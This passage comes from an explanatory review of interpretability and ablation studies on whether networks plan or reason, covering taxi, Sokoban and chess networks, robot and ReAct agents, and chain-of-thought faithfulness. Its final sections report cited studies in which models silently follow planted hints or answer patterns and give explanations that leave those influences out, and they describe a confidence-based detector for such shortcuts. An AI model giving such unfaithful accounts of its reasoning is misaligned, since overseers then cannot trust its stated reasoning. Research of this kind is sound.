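| Changed rewards | Stored values from some representation of what follows | Stored expectations from planning |
| Changed connections | Stored expectations from planning | A learner that can't plan from a planner that hasn't learned the new connections |
| Scrambled names | Reliance on familiar words from use of the stated rules | A learned method from search |
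| Longer puzzles | Sizes a system handles reliably from sizes it doesn't | Missing reasoning from reasoning with frequent slips |
| Altered riddles | Recall of a familiar answer from attention to the question | A lack of ability from a habit of answering too quickly |
| Replaced instructions | Predictions that depend on the instructions from predictions based on other clues | An inability to reason from training that never rewarded following instructions |
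| Unknown rules and goals | Stored responses to particular games from adaptation during play | Learned habits of exploration from reasoning about possible rules |

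## Tests that look inside the network

When researchers can't tell from a machine's behaviour how it picks its actions, they can examine what happens between the input and the action. Each layer of a neural network produces a long list of numbers, which are the network's internal activity. Researchers can record these numbers or change them while the network is running.

### Reading information and changing it

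A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen piece of information from a network's internal activity. To find out whether the delivery robot's network tracks the robot's location, a researcher could record the network's activity and the robot's location over thousands of trips, then train a probe to predict the location from the activity alone. The researcher would then test the probe on new trips. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one might calculate the location itself from traces of the input.

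Comparing the trained network with an untrained one helps to rule this out. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) predicted the coordinates of Manhattan intersections from the activity of a network trained on taxi routes. Their predictions accounted for 98.8% of the variation in latitude and longitude. The same method accounted for about half of the variation when they applied it to a network whose adjustable numbers were still random, so a moderately good result would have shown very little about what training had produced.

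Even a sound probe shows only that the information is in the network, not that the network uses it. In another taxi network, Beckmann and colleagues found a sign that the information easiest to read is not always what the network relies on. One method of reading the taxi's location was right 92.3% of the time and another 53.9%. But when they used each method's results to change the location that the network represented, the less accurate method changed the taxi's next move as intended more often (35.5% against 20.5%).

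An intervention tests whether a network uses a particular piece of information. Researchers change the network's internal activity, for example by removing or strengthening the information or by substituting activity recorded from a different input, and check whether the behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. If changing the location represented in the network makes the robot turn as it would from the new location, the network uses that information to choose its turns. Almost any large change can disrupt a network, so researchers also make random changes of the same size for comparison.

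### The taxi that seemed to have no map

In the best-known dispute over such evidence, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024) trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride was a line of text that gave the start, the destination and a series of directions such as north or south-west. The network had to predict the next direction and never saw a map.

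The researchers trained separate networks on shortest routes, shortest routes on a map with slightly altered distances, and random walks. They then asked for directions between pairs of places that had not been paired in training. Between 96% and 99% of the routes followed real streets, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest one 97% of the time. Nearly all of the next turns the networks rated most likely were legal, and a probe could identify the current intersection in more than 90% of cases.

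Vafa and colleagues argued that a network could pass the legal-turn test despite having learned very little. They gave the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns that hold a thousand disks each. A column is a legal choice until it is full. A program that treats every column as legal, regardless of the board, would be right in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore tested longer sequences. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible after both. The researchers generated continuations after one route and checked whether the network also accepted them after the other. The random-walk network passed for about half of the places tested, and the other two for a tenth or fewer. They also tried to draw a map from the random-walk network's routes, but the map needed streets that ran in impossible directions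 and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors didn't seem to explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

Detours made the networks less reliable. The researchers replaced some of each network's chosen turns with other legal ones, always leaving a possible route to the destination. When they replaced 1% of the turns, the network trained on shortest routes completed only about two thirds of its rides, and at 10% it completed fewer than a tenth. The random-walk network did much better, but it completed only about half of its rides when they replaced three quarters of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were fragile because their maps were incoherent.

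### A map, a compass and interference

Beckmann and colleagues examined the same random-walk network from the inside. For each intersection *v*, they averaged the network's activity over many moments when the taxi was there, and subtracted the average over all intersections:

*u_v* = *c_v* − *c̄*.

The result, *u_v*, is a pattern of activity specific to that intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, these patterns were enough to identify the taxi's location correctly at least 90% of the time.

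They then tested whether the network used the patterns. They chose two intersections, *X* and *T*, that were each one move from the destination but required different turns. With the taxi at *X*, they changed the activity *h* to

*h* + 1.5*u_T* − 1.5*u_X*,

which removes the pattern for *X* and adds the pattern for *T*. In 200 such cases, the network chose the turn that would have been right from *T* 93% of the time. It never did so without the change, and did so only 8% of the time when the researchers used the patterns of random intersections.

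The network also had information about how the streets connect. The researchers trained a probe for each direction to predict which intersection the taxi would reach by going that way. At intersections left out of training, the probes were right 89.2% of the time, including for turns the taxi didn't take.

The network tracked its position by relying on its own earlier estimates instead of adding up every move from the start. On rides of about 30 moves, the researchers could normally read the current location with 99.8% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 14.8% when they removed the network's record of past positions, but only to 99.0% when they removed its record of past moves.

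To choose a route, the network needed more than a map and a location. It also had activity that represents the direction from the taxi to its destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When they set the compass to a direction they chose, the taxi headed that way, with a typical error of 18 degrees over 12 moves. When they removed it, more than 99% of the taxi's moves were still legal, but it often failed to arrive. Its success rate fell from 94% to 23% for destinations 18 to 32 moves away, and from 100% to 68% for destinations three to six moves away, which a wandering taxi is more likely to reach by luck. Removing an equally large random part of the activity made almost no difference.

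The failures that Vafa and colleagues found came largely from interference between stored locations. The patterns for 4,516 intersections share a small part of the network's activity, so they overlap and activating one partly activates others. Normally the right pattern is the strongest, but when the signal for the true location weakens and noise grows, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but impossible where the taxi is.

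This mostly happened late in a ride when the taxi was still far from its destination. The network had seen little of this in training, where rides typically started 9 moves from the destination, while those in the map test started 32 moves away. After 60 moves, a taxi in training was almost never still 20 moves from its goal. In the researchers' own long rides, 5.4% of moments fit that description, but 57% of the illegal turns happened then. Repeated detours had the same effect because they kept pushing the taxi away from its goal.

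Many mix-ups did no harm. Intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar patterns, so a turn chosen for the wrong intersection is often legal at the actual one. The network could then use its record of recent positions to recover.

To check their explanation, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct location after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the share completed despite detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. So interference explains some of the trouble with detours, but probably not all of it. The researchers also looked at 94 pairs of routes that had failed the continuation test. In every pair, the network had correctly identified the shared intersection after both routes and made its mistakes later, on the long continuations. Failing the test therefore didn't show that the network had failed to recognise the place.

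The original conclusion holds up better for the other two networks:

| Trained on | Intersections identified reliably | Next intersection read correctly | Error when following a set compass | Rides completed with frequent detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 25.8° | 0.0% |
| Altered shortest routes | 17.1% | 12.2% | 23.2° | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 18.1° | 63.1% |

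The network trained on shortest routes is good evidence that learned patterns can be enough for a new instance. It found the shortest route on nearly all new trips, although its map was poor by these measures. But the definition of goal pursuit also requires adjusting to disruptions, and the network couldn't do this when something pushed it off its route. Its training may explain both results. Shortest routes never include a wrong turn, so the network had no examples of recovering from one. Random walks, by contrast, visit the same places from many directions.

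### Whether following a compass is reasoning

The random-walk network's position tracking comes close to reasoning under the working definition. Each position estimate represents the result of a move, builds on earlier estimates and affects which turns the network favours, much like following five cups through a series of swaps. But the network works out only where the taxi is now, not where different turns would take it.

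The choice of direction looks much more like a pattern-based response. The network tends to choose turns that are legal at the current intersection and turns that point towards the destination, and Beckmann and colleagues showed that separate mechanisms produce these two tendencies. This is the same kind of heuristic as taking whichever corridor points most directly towards the mail room. It presumably works well on Manhattan's grid, where heading in the right direction rarely leads to a dead end, but would work less well in a maze.

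The network might still look ahead. Its activity contains information about where each available turn leads, and it could use this to compare routes. Beckmann and colleagues didn't test whether it does, and their results don't require it to. If it doesn't look ahead, the network reaches most new destinations by using a world model without planning in it, which the world-model theorem allows.

But a compass and a rough idea of which turns are legal are not enough to keep long rides on real streets. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller network through training and found that it acquired these abilities first. After 1,500 of its 300,000 training updates, it had a working compass and predicted the exact set of legal turns 87% of the time. But it could reliably identify only 8.8% of intersections, and only 3.3% of its long rides stayed on real streets. By the end of training, the last two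 figures had risen to 99.6% and 95%. So accurate tracking of location seems to matter a great deal, even if look-ahead doesn't.

### Plans in a box-pushing network

Sokoban is a better test than taxi navigation of whether training without a model can produce planning. A taxi can usually recover from a wrong turn by going round the block, but a box pushed into a corner in Sokoban can't be moved out.

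The model-free network of Guez and colleagues processes each position several times before it moves, passing its results from one round to the next. It solved 99% of new levels of the kind it had trained on. Those levels had four boxes, and its success rate dropped by only 3.5 percentage points on levels with seven. When the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, giving it more time to process the same position, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. These results suggest that the network plans, but they don't establish it.

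Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans themselves in a network of the same design. Its levels were eight-by-eight grids with four boxes. The researchers guessed that the network would plan square by square, so they trained probes to read, for each square, whether the player would later step onto it and from which side, and whether a box would be pushed off it and in which direction.

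The answers depend on what the network goes on to do, so nobody can read them directly from the board. Probes that received the network's activity did far better than probes that received only the position. Each main probe received the activity for only one square and had 160 adjustable numbers, so it was probably not solving the level itself.

When the researchers drew these predictions on the board as arrows, they usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Some paths grew forwards from a box, and others backwards from a target. The network also seemed to drop bad plans. In one case, it represented a direct route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the direct route was impossible. When the researchers gave the network five extra steps of computation, its predictions of its own later moves became more accurate.

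They then changed the network's plans. They built levels with a short route, which the network would normally take, and a long one. To make it take the long one, they added the pattern for "never step here" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. In the network's last layer, this worked in 98.8% of cases for the player's route and 80.6% for a box's route, compared with about 28% and 4% for random patterns of similar size. In the first layer, changing a box's route worked in 56.2% of cases, compared with 31.5% for random patterns.

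In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, marking squares as "never step here" also changed the network's predictions for squares further along the long route, which the researchers had not altered. This fits a revised plan better than a simple reaction to a blocked path. The change of route alone would be weaker evidence, because the marks might act like a wall, and a network that responded only to its immediate surroundings could then take the other way.

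Together, these results meet the working definition fairly well. The network represents moves it hasn't made, the parts of a plan connect and improve over time, and changing those parts changes what the network does. The evidence that it evaluates plans is the weakest, because it comes mainly from selected examples. Still, model-free training was enough to produce all of this.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

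The case for learned patterns relies heavily on chess networks that play well without a search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines one of these, the policy network of Leela Chess Zero. The network has 15 layers and 109 million adjustable numbers, and it gives a probability to each legal move. It keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can look for information about a move in the activity for the squares that move involves.

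The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning move, then removed those that a weaker network could solve, since these might not need look-ahead. They also removed those that Leela's network got wrong, because there was no reason to expect it to represent the correct continuation in these. That left about 22,500. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If the network looks ahead, it should have and use information about h4 before it moves the knight.

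To test this, the researchers changed one detail of each position so that Leela's network preferred a different first move but the weaker network hardly reacted. They then ran Leela's network on the original position while replacing its activity on one square with activity from the changed version. In one of the later layers, replacing the activity on the square where the player's second move would land was typically enough to reduce a 50% probability for the correct first move to 13%. The effect was much smaller for all other squares except the one changed on the board and the one where the first move lands. The most important of those other squares had an effect large enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

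A transformer passes information between parts of its input through components called attention heads. The researchers also found that one head in the twelfth layer often linked the landing square of the player's second move to that of the first. For each puzzle, they set the strength of this link, one of about 1.5 million such numbers, to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was large enough to lower a 50% probability for the correct move to 18% or less.

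Other heads followed the way particular pieces move, for example by linking squares a knight's move apart. When the researchers stopped these heads from carrying information away from the square where the second move would land, the network's choice suffered badly in 60% of the puzzles tested. Doing the same with heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that the network works out what the piece would do once it arrived there, such as the rook giving checkmate from h4.

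Finally, a probe could identify the player's second move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe managed only 15% on an untrained network.

These results come from positions chosen because they were likely to require look-ahead, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. The selection also favoured one kind of tactic. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent replied on the square where the first move had landed, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker when the opponent replied on a different square. The researchers also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternative lines.

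Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined how far ahead the network looks and whether it considers alternative moves. He found that the player's third move also influenced the first in many puzzles, with weak signs that the fourth did too, which seemed to be near the network's limit. The attention head in the twelfth layer played a similar role for moves at different distances, so the network appears to reuse one mechanism rather than have a separate one for each step. This mechanism also depended on the type of position and was especially important when checkmate was near.

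To test whether the network compares alternatives, he selected 609 puzzles in which it gave almost equal probability to two first moves, each leading to a different continuation. Disrupting the later move in one continuation often made the network more likely to choose the other first move. A network that compared where the two moves lead would behave this way.

Cruz says he can't definitively tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. Under the working definition the two can overlap, since reasoning can use learned patterns at every step. It matters more whether the network derives the second move from the position the first would create, or recognises the two moves as a familiar pair. The heads that trace a piece's effects from its future square are evidence for the first explanation. But nobody has described the whole process, so it could still involve both.

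### Solutions found and then overruled

Look-ahead can work without determining which move the network plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same chess network by reading out the move it would choose if its later layers added nothing. They found many "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the full network played a different one. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

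Some of these solutions might have been luck, since the early layers play badly and a correct move could turn up by chance in any of several layers. To check, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. The look-ahead still seemed to be working. The network represented later moves of the winning line, and disrupting those representations reduced the probability it gave to the winning move, though by somewhat less than in the solved puzzles.

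The network apparently played too cautiously. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and nearly half led to checkmate. In 68%, the network played a quiet move instead of the winning one. A separate output of the network, which estimates who will win, rated the position after the winning move above the position after the chosen move in 97% of cases. When the researchers changed the network's activity to make it play less cautiously, it found the winning move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

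A preference for safety is usually sensible in chess, since most sacrifices lose. In these positions, the network had apparently found the checkmate by looking ahead, but its preference for safety led it to play a different move. Under the working definition, that move didn't come from its reasoning. A researcher who saw only the move would probably have concluded that the network couldn't find the checkmate.

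These studies cast doubt on the claim that searchless chess is mere pattern matching. Jenner and colleagues note that Ruoss and colleagues' network is similar to Leela's in design and strength, so it may also look ahead internally. Nobody has shown that it does, and the evidence that Leela's network looks ahead comes from hard tactical positions. In ordinary positions, both networks may rely mostly on patterns. But the argument from chess depends on a machine that succeeds without reasoning, and the lack of a search program is no longer enough to show that a machine does so.

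The studies show that one network relies on look-ahead in some positions, not that strong chess requires it. Another network might detect the same tactics in a different way, and the forgotten puzzles show that even this network's choice of move often depends on a general preference instead.

### Words that a language model has yet to write

A language model could look ahead in a similar way, for instance by choosing a rhyme and then writing a line that leads up to it. Jenner and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pal and colleagues, who could to some extent predict a language model's upcoming words from its internal activity.

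Pal and colleagues' study is weaker evidence of look-ahead than the chess results. Text is often predictable, so information that helps a model choose the next word may also reveal the one after, even if the model has no plan. To show look-ahead, researchers would need to change the model's representation of the later word and see whether it then writes different words leading up to it. The study didn't focus on whether the later word influenced the present one.

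Finding the right information inside a language model also doesn't guarantee the model will use it. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lepori and colleagues, who found that language models can form a useful representation from the text they are given and then fail to use it when a task requires them to.

The taxi case also affects how to interpret older tests of language models. Vafa and colleagues gave several models puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other, scoring only 0.21 out of 1 on this test. They concluded that a language model can solve such puzzles without a coherent model of the situation. That may be right, but the random-walk taxi network failed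 the same kind of test even though it represented the shared location correctly. Without looking inside GPT-4, nobody can tell whether it represented the seating incorrectly or made poor use of a correct representation.

### What these methods can miss

Researchers usually have to guess in advance what a network represents and where. Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would represent two facts about each square, and Jenner and colleagues guessed that it would store future moves on the squares where pieces land. Both guesses worked. If a network planned in other terms, such as groups of boxes or general aims, the same tests might find nothing, so a negative result doesn't show that a network isn't planning.

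Interventions can also miss something that is present in the network. In one test, Beckmann and colleagues added the pattern for an intersection, gave the network a move, and checked whether the pattern for the next intersection grew. In the later part of training, a smaller network's score on this test fell from 59% to 32%, even though its information about street connections, as measured by a probe, improved from 72% to 83%. The researchers suspect that the test had become too artificial, because it supplied only one earlier position and the network had learned to rely on several.

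A successful intervention can show that a network uses look-ahead, but to show that a network succeeds without reasoning, researchers would have to rule out every form that reasoning could take inside it. The taxi's compass is a promising candidate for goal pursuit without look-ahead because it explains so much of the behaviour, but this doesn't prove that the network works without look-ahead.

The networks also operated in small, closed worlds. In chess and Sokoban the player sees the whole board, and Manhattan's streets never changed. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they say it remains unknown whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in a general environment. They also tested their interventions on only 25 hand-made levels of each type, which they rotated and reflected to produce 200.

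Few of these tests used highly unfamiliar situations. Bush and colleagues give examples of the Sokoban network revising its plan when walls appeared or disappeared during a level, but the chess studies used ordinary rules throughout. Cruz suggests testing look-ahead on chess with slightly different rules. Mészáros and colleagues' network still made legal moves on unfamiliar boards, but it played badly. Examining such a network's internals might show whether it had stopped looking ahead or was still looking ahead but misjudging the positions it reached.

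## Tests that remove or alter written reasoning

If a machine writes out its reasoning, researchers can switch the text off, cut it short or replace it, and measure again how often the machine reaches its goal. This is easier than looking inside the network, which requires access to it and a good guess about what it represents. If the machine succeeds less often without the text, that suggests, but doesn't prove, that it needed to reason.

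But written reasoning can play three different roles. Suppose the delivery robot writes "The lift is out of order, so take the stairs and turn left" before it moves. The network may read these words back and use them to choose the turn, which makes the text part of the computation. Learning to write about lifts and stairs may instead have taught the network to notice them during training. Or the robot may have already chosen the stairs, and the text only justifies that choice.

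If the text carries out the computation, the robot should do worse without it. If the text only helped in training, the robot should do just as well without writing it, but a robot that never trained on such text should do worse. If the text only justifies the choice, removing it during training or use shouldn't affect performance. The same text can play more than one role. A network can also reason internally, as the chess and Sokoban networks seem to, so a machine that succeeds without writing may still be reasoning.

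### Robots that write before they move

In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a network to control a robot arm from a camera image and a written instruction. One version chose each movement directly. Another, with the same base model and training demonstrations, first wrote an "embodied chain of thought". This restated the task, listed a plan, named the current sub-task and the direction to move, and gave the positions of the gripper and the objects in the image.

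The researchers tested each version in 314 trials, many with unfamiliar objects or instructions. Writing raised the success rate from 44% to 66% with the usual camera view and from 30% to 64% with an unfamiliar one. In the unfamiliar view, success at "put the edible object in the bowl" rose from 13% to 100%. With the usual view, however, the version that wrote succeeded less often at putting a mushroom in a tall cup (30% against 80%).

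A third version wrote about the plan and sub-tasks but not about positions or movements, and it succeeded 48% of the time in both views. With the usual view, the plan added only 4 points and the remaining text added 18. The plan fits the working definition of reasoning because it represents later steps, but much of the benefit came from text about where things were and which way to move next.

The researchers also altered the robot's written reasoning. A person could interrupt each attempt once with advice, such as where to find the screwdriver. ChatGPT rewrote the reasoning to match, and the robot continued from the new text. Zawalski and colleagues report a 48% increase in success on difficult tasks where the robot had succeeded 32% of the time. The new text clearly influenced the robot's movements, but it also gave the robot information it had lacked.

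These experiments don't show whether the robot needed to write when it acted, because the version that wrote had also learned from the reasoning text in training. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of learning from the text from the effect of writing it by training robots on the text and then running them without it. One robot learned to write the reasoning, then learned the movements alone. Another learned to write before moving, but some of its training examples left out the text so that it could also act without writing.

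| What the robot learned from | Writes before moving | Simulation, with objects moved and distracting objects added | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movements only | No | 58.9% | 50.5% |
| Reasoning first, then movements | No | 63.9% | 69.4% |
| Reasoning in some examples | No | 69.1% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning in every example | Yes | 68.2% | 77.5% |

In simulation, the version of the robot trained with text in some examples did as well without writing as the version that always wrote, so the text had helped in training but the robot no longer needed it. On the real robot, training on the text gave only part of the benefit. The two versions that didn't write gained 19 and 10 points over the one that had learned only movements, while the version that wrote gained 27. With only about 111 attempts per version, the gap between the better version that didn't write (69.4%) and the one that did (77.5%)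 could be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the 90 simulated tasks were so similar that the network could absorb the reasoning. The real robot's training data covered thousands of tasks. The robot picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle more often when it didn't write out its reasoning.

Even with unfamiliar objects, writing out reasoning didn't always help. Both robots that had trained on reasoning but didn't write it out put a watermelon on a towel 83.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the robot that did. The robot that had learned only movements never succeeded. But when reaching for a ketchup bottle, wrench or mallet, the robot that wrote out its reasoning succeeded 66.7% of the time, and the others at most 22.2%. These figures are rough because each task was attempted only a few times.

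Extra computing time alone didn't explain the benefit either. When the researchers gave the simulated robot empty "thinking tokens" instead of reasoning text, its average success rate fell by almost 4 points, so the content of the text mattered, at least during training. The robots that succeeded without writing may still have represented the same plans and positions internally, but Chen and colleagues' comparison of success rates can't show whether they did.

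### What drives ReAct agents

Language models can also write thoughts between actions. ReAct, a prompting method from 2022, shows the model worked examples of an agent doing this, for the model to follow. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested the method in AlfWorld, a text game in which an agent finds and handles household objects. They rewrote the thoughts in the examples and measured how often each model completed its task.

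| Thoughts in the examples | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, placed between actions | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| Useful, all placed at the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50% |
| A stock phrase with no useful content | 30% | 41% | 36.6% | 30% |

The three OpenAI models did about as well with the stock phrase as with the useful thoughts, or better, but Claude Opus lost almost half of its successes when given the stock phrase. Verma and colleagues conclude that the content of the thoughts has little influence on success, but they tested only four models, and Claude Opus is a large exception.

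Success fell sharply when the worked examples showed a different kind of task, even though the game's rules and many of the actions were the same. For instance, a model might see examples of putting one object somewhere and then have to put two objects there. Verma and colleagues take this as evidence that the models were retrieving solutions from similar examples instead of reasoning. That may be right for the models they tested, but those models are now old, and the experiment changed the thoughts in the examples rather than directly removing the thoughts the models wrote themselves.

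Comparisons of newer models with and without written reasoning give mixed results. In tests by Shojaee and colleagues, long reasoning helped only on medium-sized puzzles. Qwen3 models tested by He and colleagues almost always failed without written steps. But in both studies, the models had to solve a stated problem without acting and observing the result. An agent in a household game sees what each action does, which may replace some of the written reasoning.

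### Training on the wrong maze's reasoning

Replacing the reasoning in training tests whether its content matters. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers to find paths through mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. The training text came from A*, a standard search program that gives each square *n* a score of

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*),

where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the number of rows plus columns between the square and the goal. If a square is 6 steps from the start, and the goal is 3 columns and 2 rows away, its score is 6 + 5 = 11. The program always explores the square with the lowest score next. Its written record lists the squares it considers, with both numbers for each.

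The researchers trained three networks, each on 500,000 mazes without loops. The first learned to give only the path, and the second learned to write the search record and then the path. The third trained on shuffled records, so it learned to write a search of a different maze before giving the correct path for its own.

| What the network learned to write | New mazes without loops | Cave-like mazes, which can have loops |
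|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct search, then path | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Search of another maze, then path | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The irrelevant searches helped as much as the correct ones, although none of the third network's searches were valid for the maze it was solving. Among networks trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, the one trained on irrelevant searches solved 95.4% of the cave-like mazes, compared with 62.1% for the one trained on correct searches. So a machine can do much better when it writes before answering, even if the text is not sound reasoning about the problem.

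Even networks trained on correct searches sometimes found correct paths without writing a valid search. For the network trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, 81.1% of its correct paths on such mazes came after a valid search. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1% but lowered that share to 43.4%.

There are two reasons not to conclude that the content of reasoning is generally unimportant. First, the validity test is strict. A single illegal step makes a whole search invalid, so a search that fails may still have been mostly correct and useful. Second, content clearly mattered in the equation experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, where writing out each new equation helped far more than writing only the operations.

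The irrelevant text also gives a network many extra passes before it answers. It might use them to work out the path internally while writing about another maze. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Pfau and colleagues in which meaningless filler tokens let models solve problems they had previously failed. Empty tokens didn't help Chen and colleagues' robots, so the effect seems to depend on the network, its training and the task.

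Valmeekam and colleagues also trained networks on mixtures of correct and irrelevant searches. A small share of irrelevant searches lowered accuracy, but larger shares raised it again until it matched or exceeded the accuracy with correct searches. They conclude that consistency in the training text matters more than correctness. The initial drop suggests that networks trained mainly on correct searches were using what they wrote, since otherwise a few irrelevant searches should have done little harm.

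Most of these results come from small networks trained on one kind of puzzle. The researchers got broadly similar results when they trained Qwen3-8B, a larger language model, in the same ways, but its earlier training makes those results harder to interpret.

### Whether the text describes the process

Even if written reasoning helps a model, it may poorly describe how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful if it correctly describes the important causes of the answer and how they fit together. They set out four conditions, which a simple problem can illustrate. A model must find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. It works out that the third side is 13 cm and adds the sides to get 30 cm.

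- Causal relevance: the individual steps make a difference. If the model would still answer 30 after someone changed the third side to 16 in its working, that step was not relevant.
- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the steps. If the prompt falsely states that the sides add up to 32 and the model copies this, its answer does not depend on the working.
- Completeness: the text mentions every important influence on the answer, including any hint.
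- Soundness: the steps follow proper standards, such as the rules of logic.

The working definition of reasoning requires something like the first two, because the steps have to affect the result. It doesn't require completeness or soundness. A person can reason her way to an answer and forget to mention a hint that helped. Barez and colleagues say soundness isn't strictly necessary for faithfulness, because a model can reason incorrectly and describe that reasoning accurately.

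Barez and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who arranged multiple-choice example questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position. Models often followed the pattern even when it led them to a wrong answer, but their explanations never mentioned it. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using a planted answer only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues also cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that tests of this kind can overstate unfaithfulness.

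In another case they cite, Lindsey and colleagues studied the internal process Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. The model relied partly on stored patterns for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That description was incomplete, but the answer was right, and part of the internal process did calculate the sum.

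Deleting or editing a step gives more direct evidence about whether the model uses it, but the result can overstate or understate the step's importance. An edited chain of thought may be unlike anything the model would normally write, so the model may fail because the text is strange rather than because the step mattered. Models can also reach the same answer in several ways. If someone deletes "144 = 12 × 12" and the model still gives the square root of 144 as 12, it may have recalled a memorised fact. The deletion then shows that the model didn't need the step, but not whether it would have used the step if it had been left in.

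Barez and colleagues also discuss the view that written reasoning is a necessary part of the computation in hard tasks. This fits the argument that some long problems take more steps than a network can perform in one pass. On this view, researchers should judge faithfulness task by task, because a model might compute the answer to an easy problem before it starts writing but depend on the text for a hard one.

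### Confidence that rises too early

If a model has settled on an answer before it writes its reasoning, it should be confident from the start. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, use this to detect what they call shortcut reasoning. They cut off a chain of thought after each step, make the model begin its answer, and look at the probabilities it gives to each possible next token. Their measure of confidence is

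*C* = Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability of token *i*. The closer *C* is to zero, the more settled the model is. If it gives two tokens a 50% chance each, *C* is about −0.69. If it gives one token 99% and the other 1%, *C* is about −0.06. The method adds up confidence over the whole chain of thought, so a model that is confident early gets a higher score than one whose confidence grows gradually.

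To test the method, the researchers needed examples of models using shortcuts. In some, the prompt included a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, which was always the correct one. In others, they had trained the model on maths questions whose number in the list was also the answer. They then removed the hint, and if the model's answer went from right to wrong, they classified its original response as shortcut reasoning.

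Early confidence was a useful but imperfect sign of a shortcut. For one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, the method scored a shortcut response higher than a faithful one about 78% of the time on maths questions with the professor's hint. On coding questions, this fell to 64%, while guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o, which looked for shortcuts by reading the text, did worse than this method, though sometimes only slightly.

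A model may also be confident early because the question is easy, or because it has already reasoned internally in a single pass. High confidence at the start suggests that the model didn't need the rest of the text to choose its answer, but doesn't show how it chose.

Removing the hint has a similar limitation, as one of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows. A class has 93 students, all of whom take maths, a language or both. If 70 take maths and 54 take a language, then 31 take both and 39 take only maths. With the hint, the model worked this out and answered 39. Without it, the model again worked out 39 but then switched to 28, claiming that this would fit the typical answer options. The test therefore classifies the first response as a shortcut, even though the model could calculate the answer without the hint and only failed to give it reliably.
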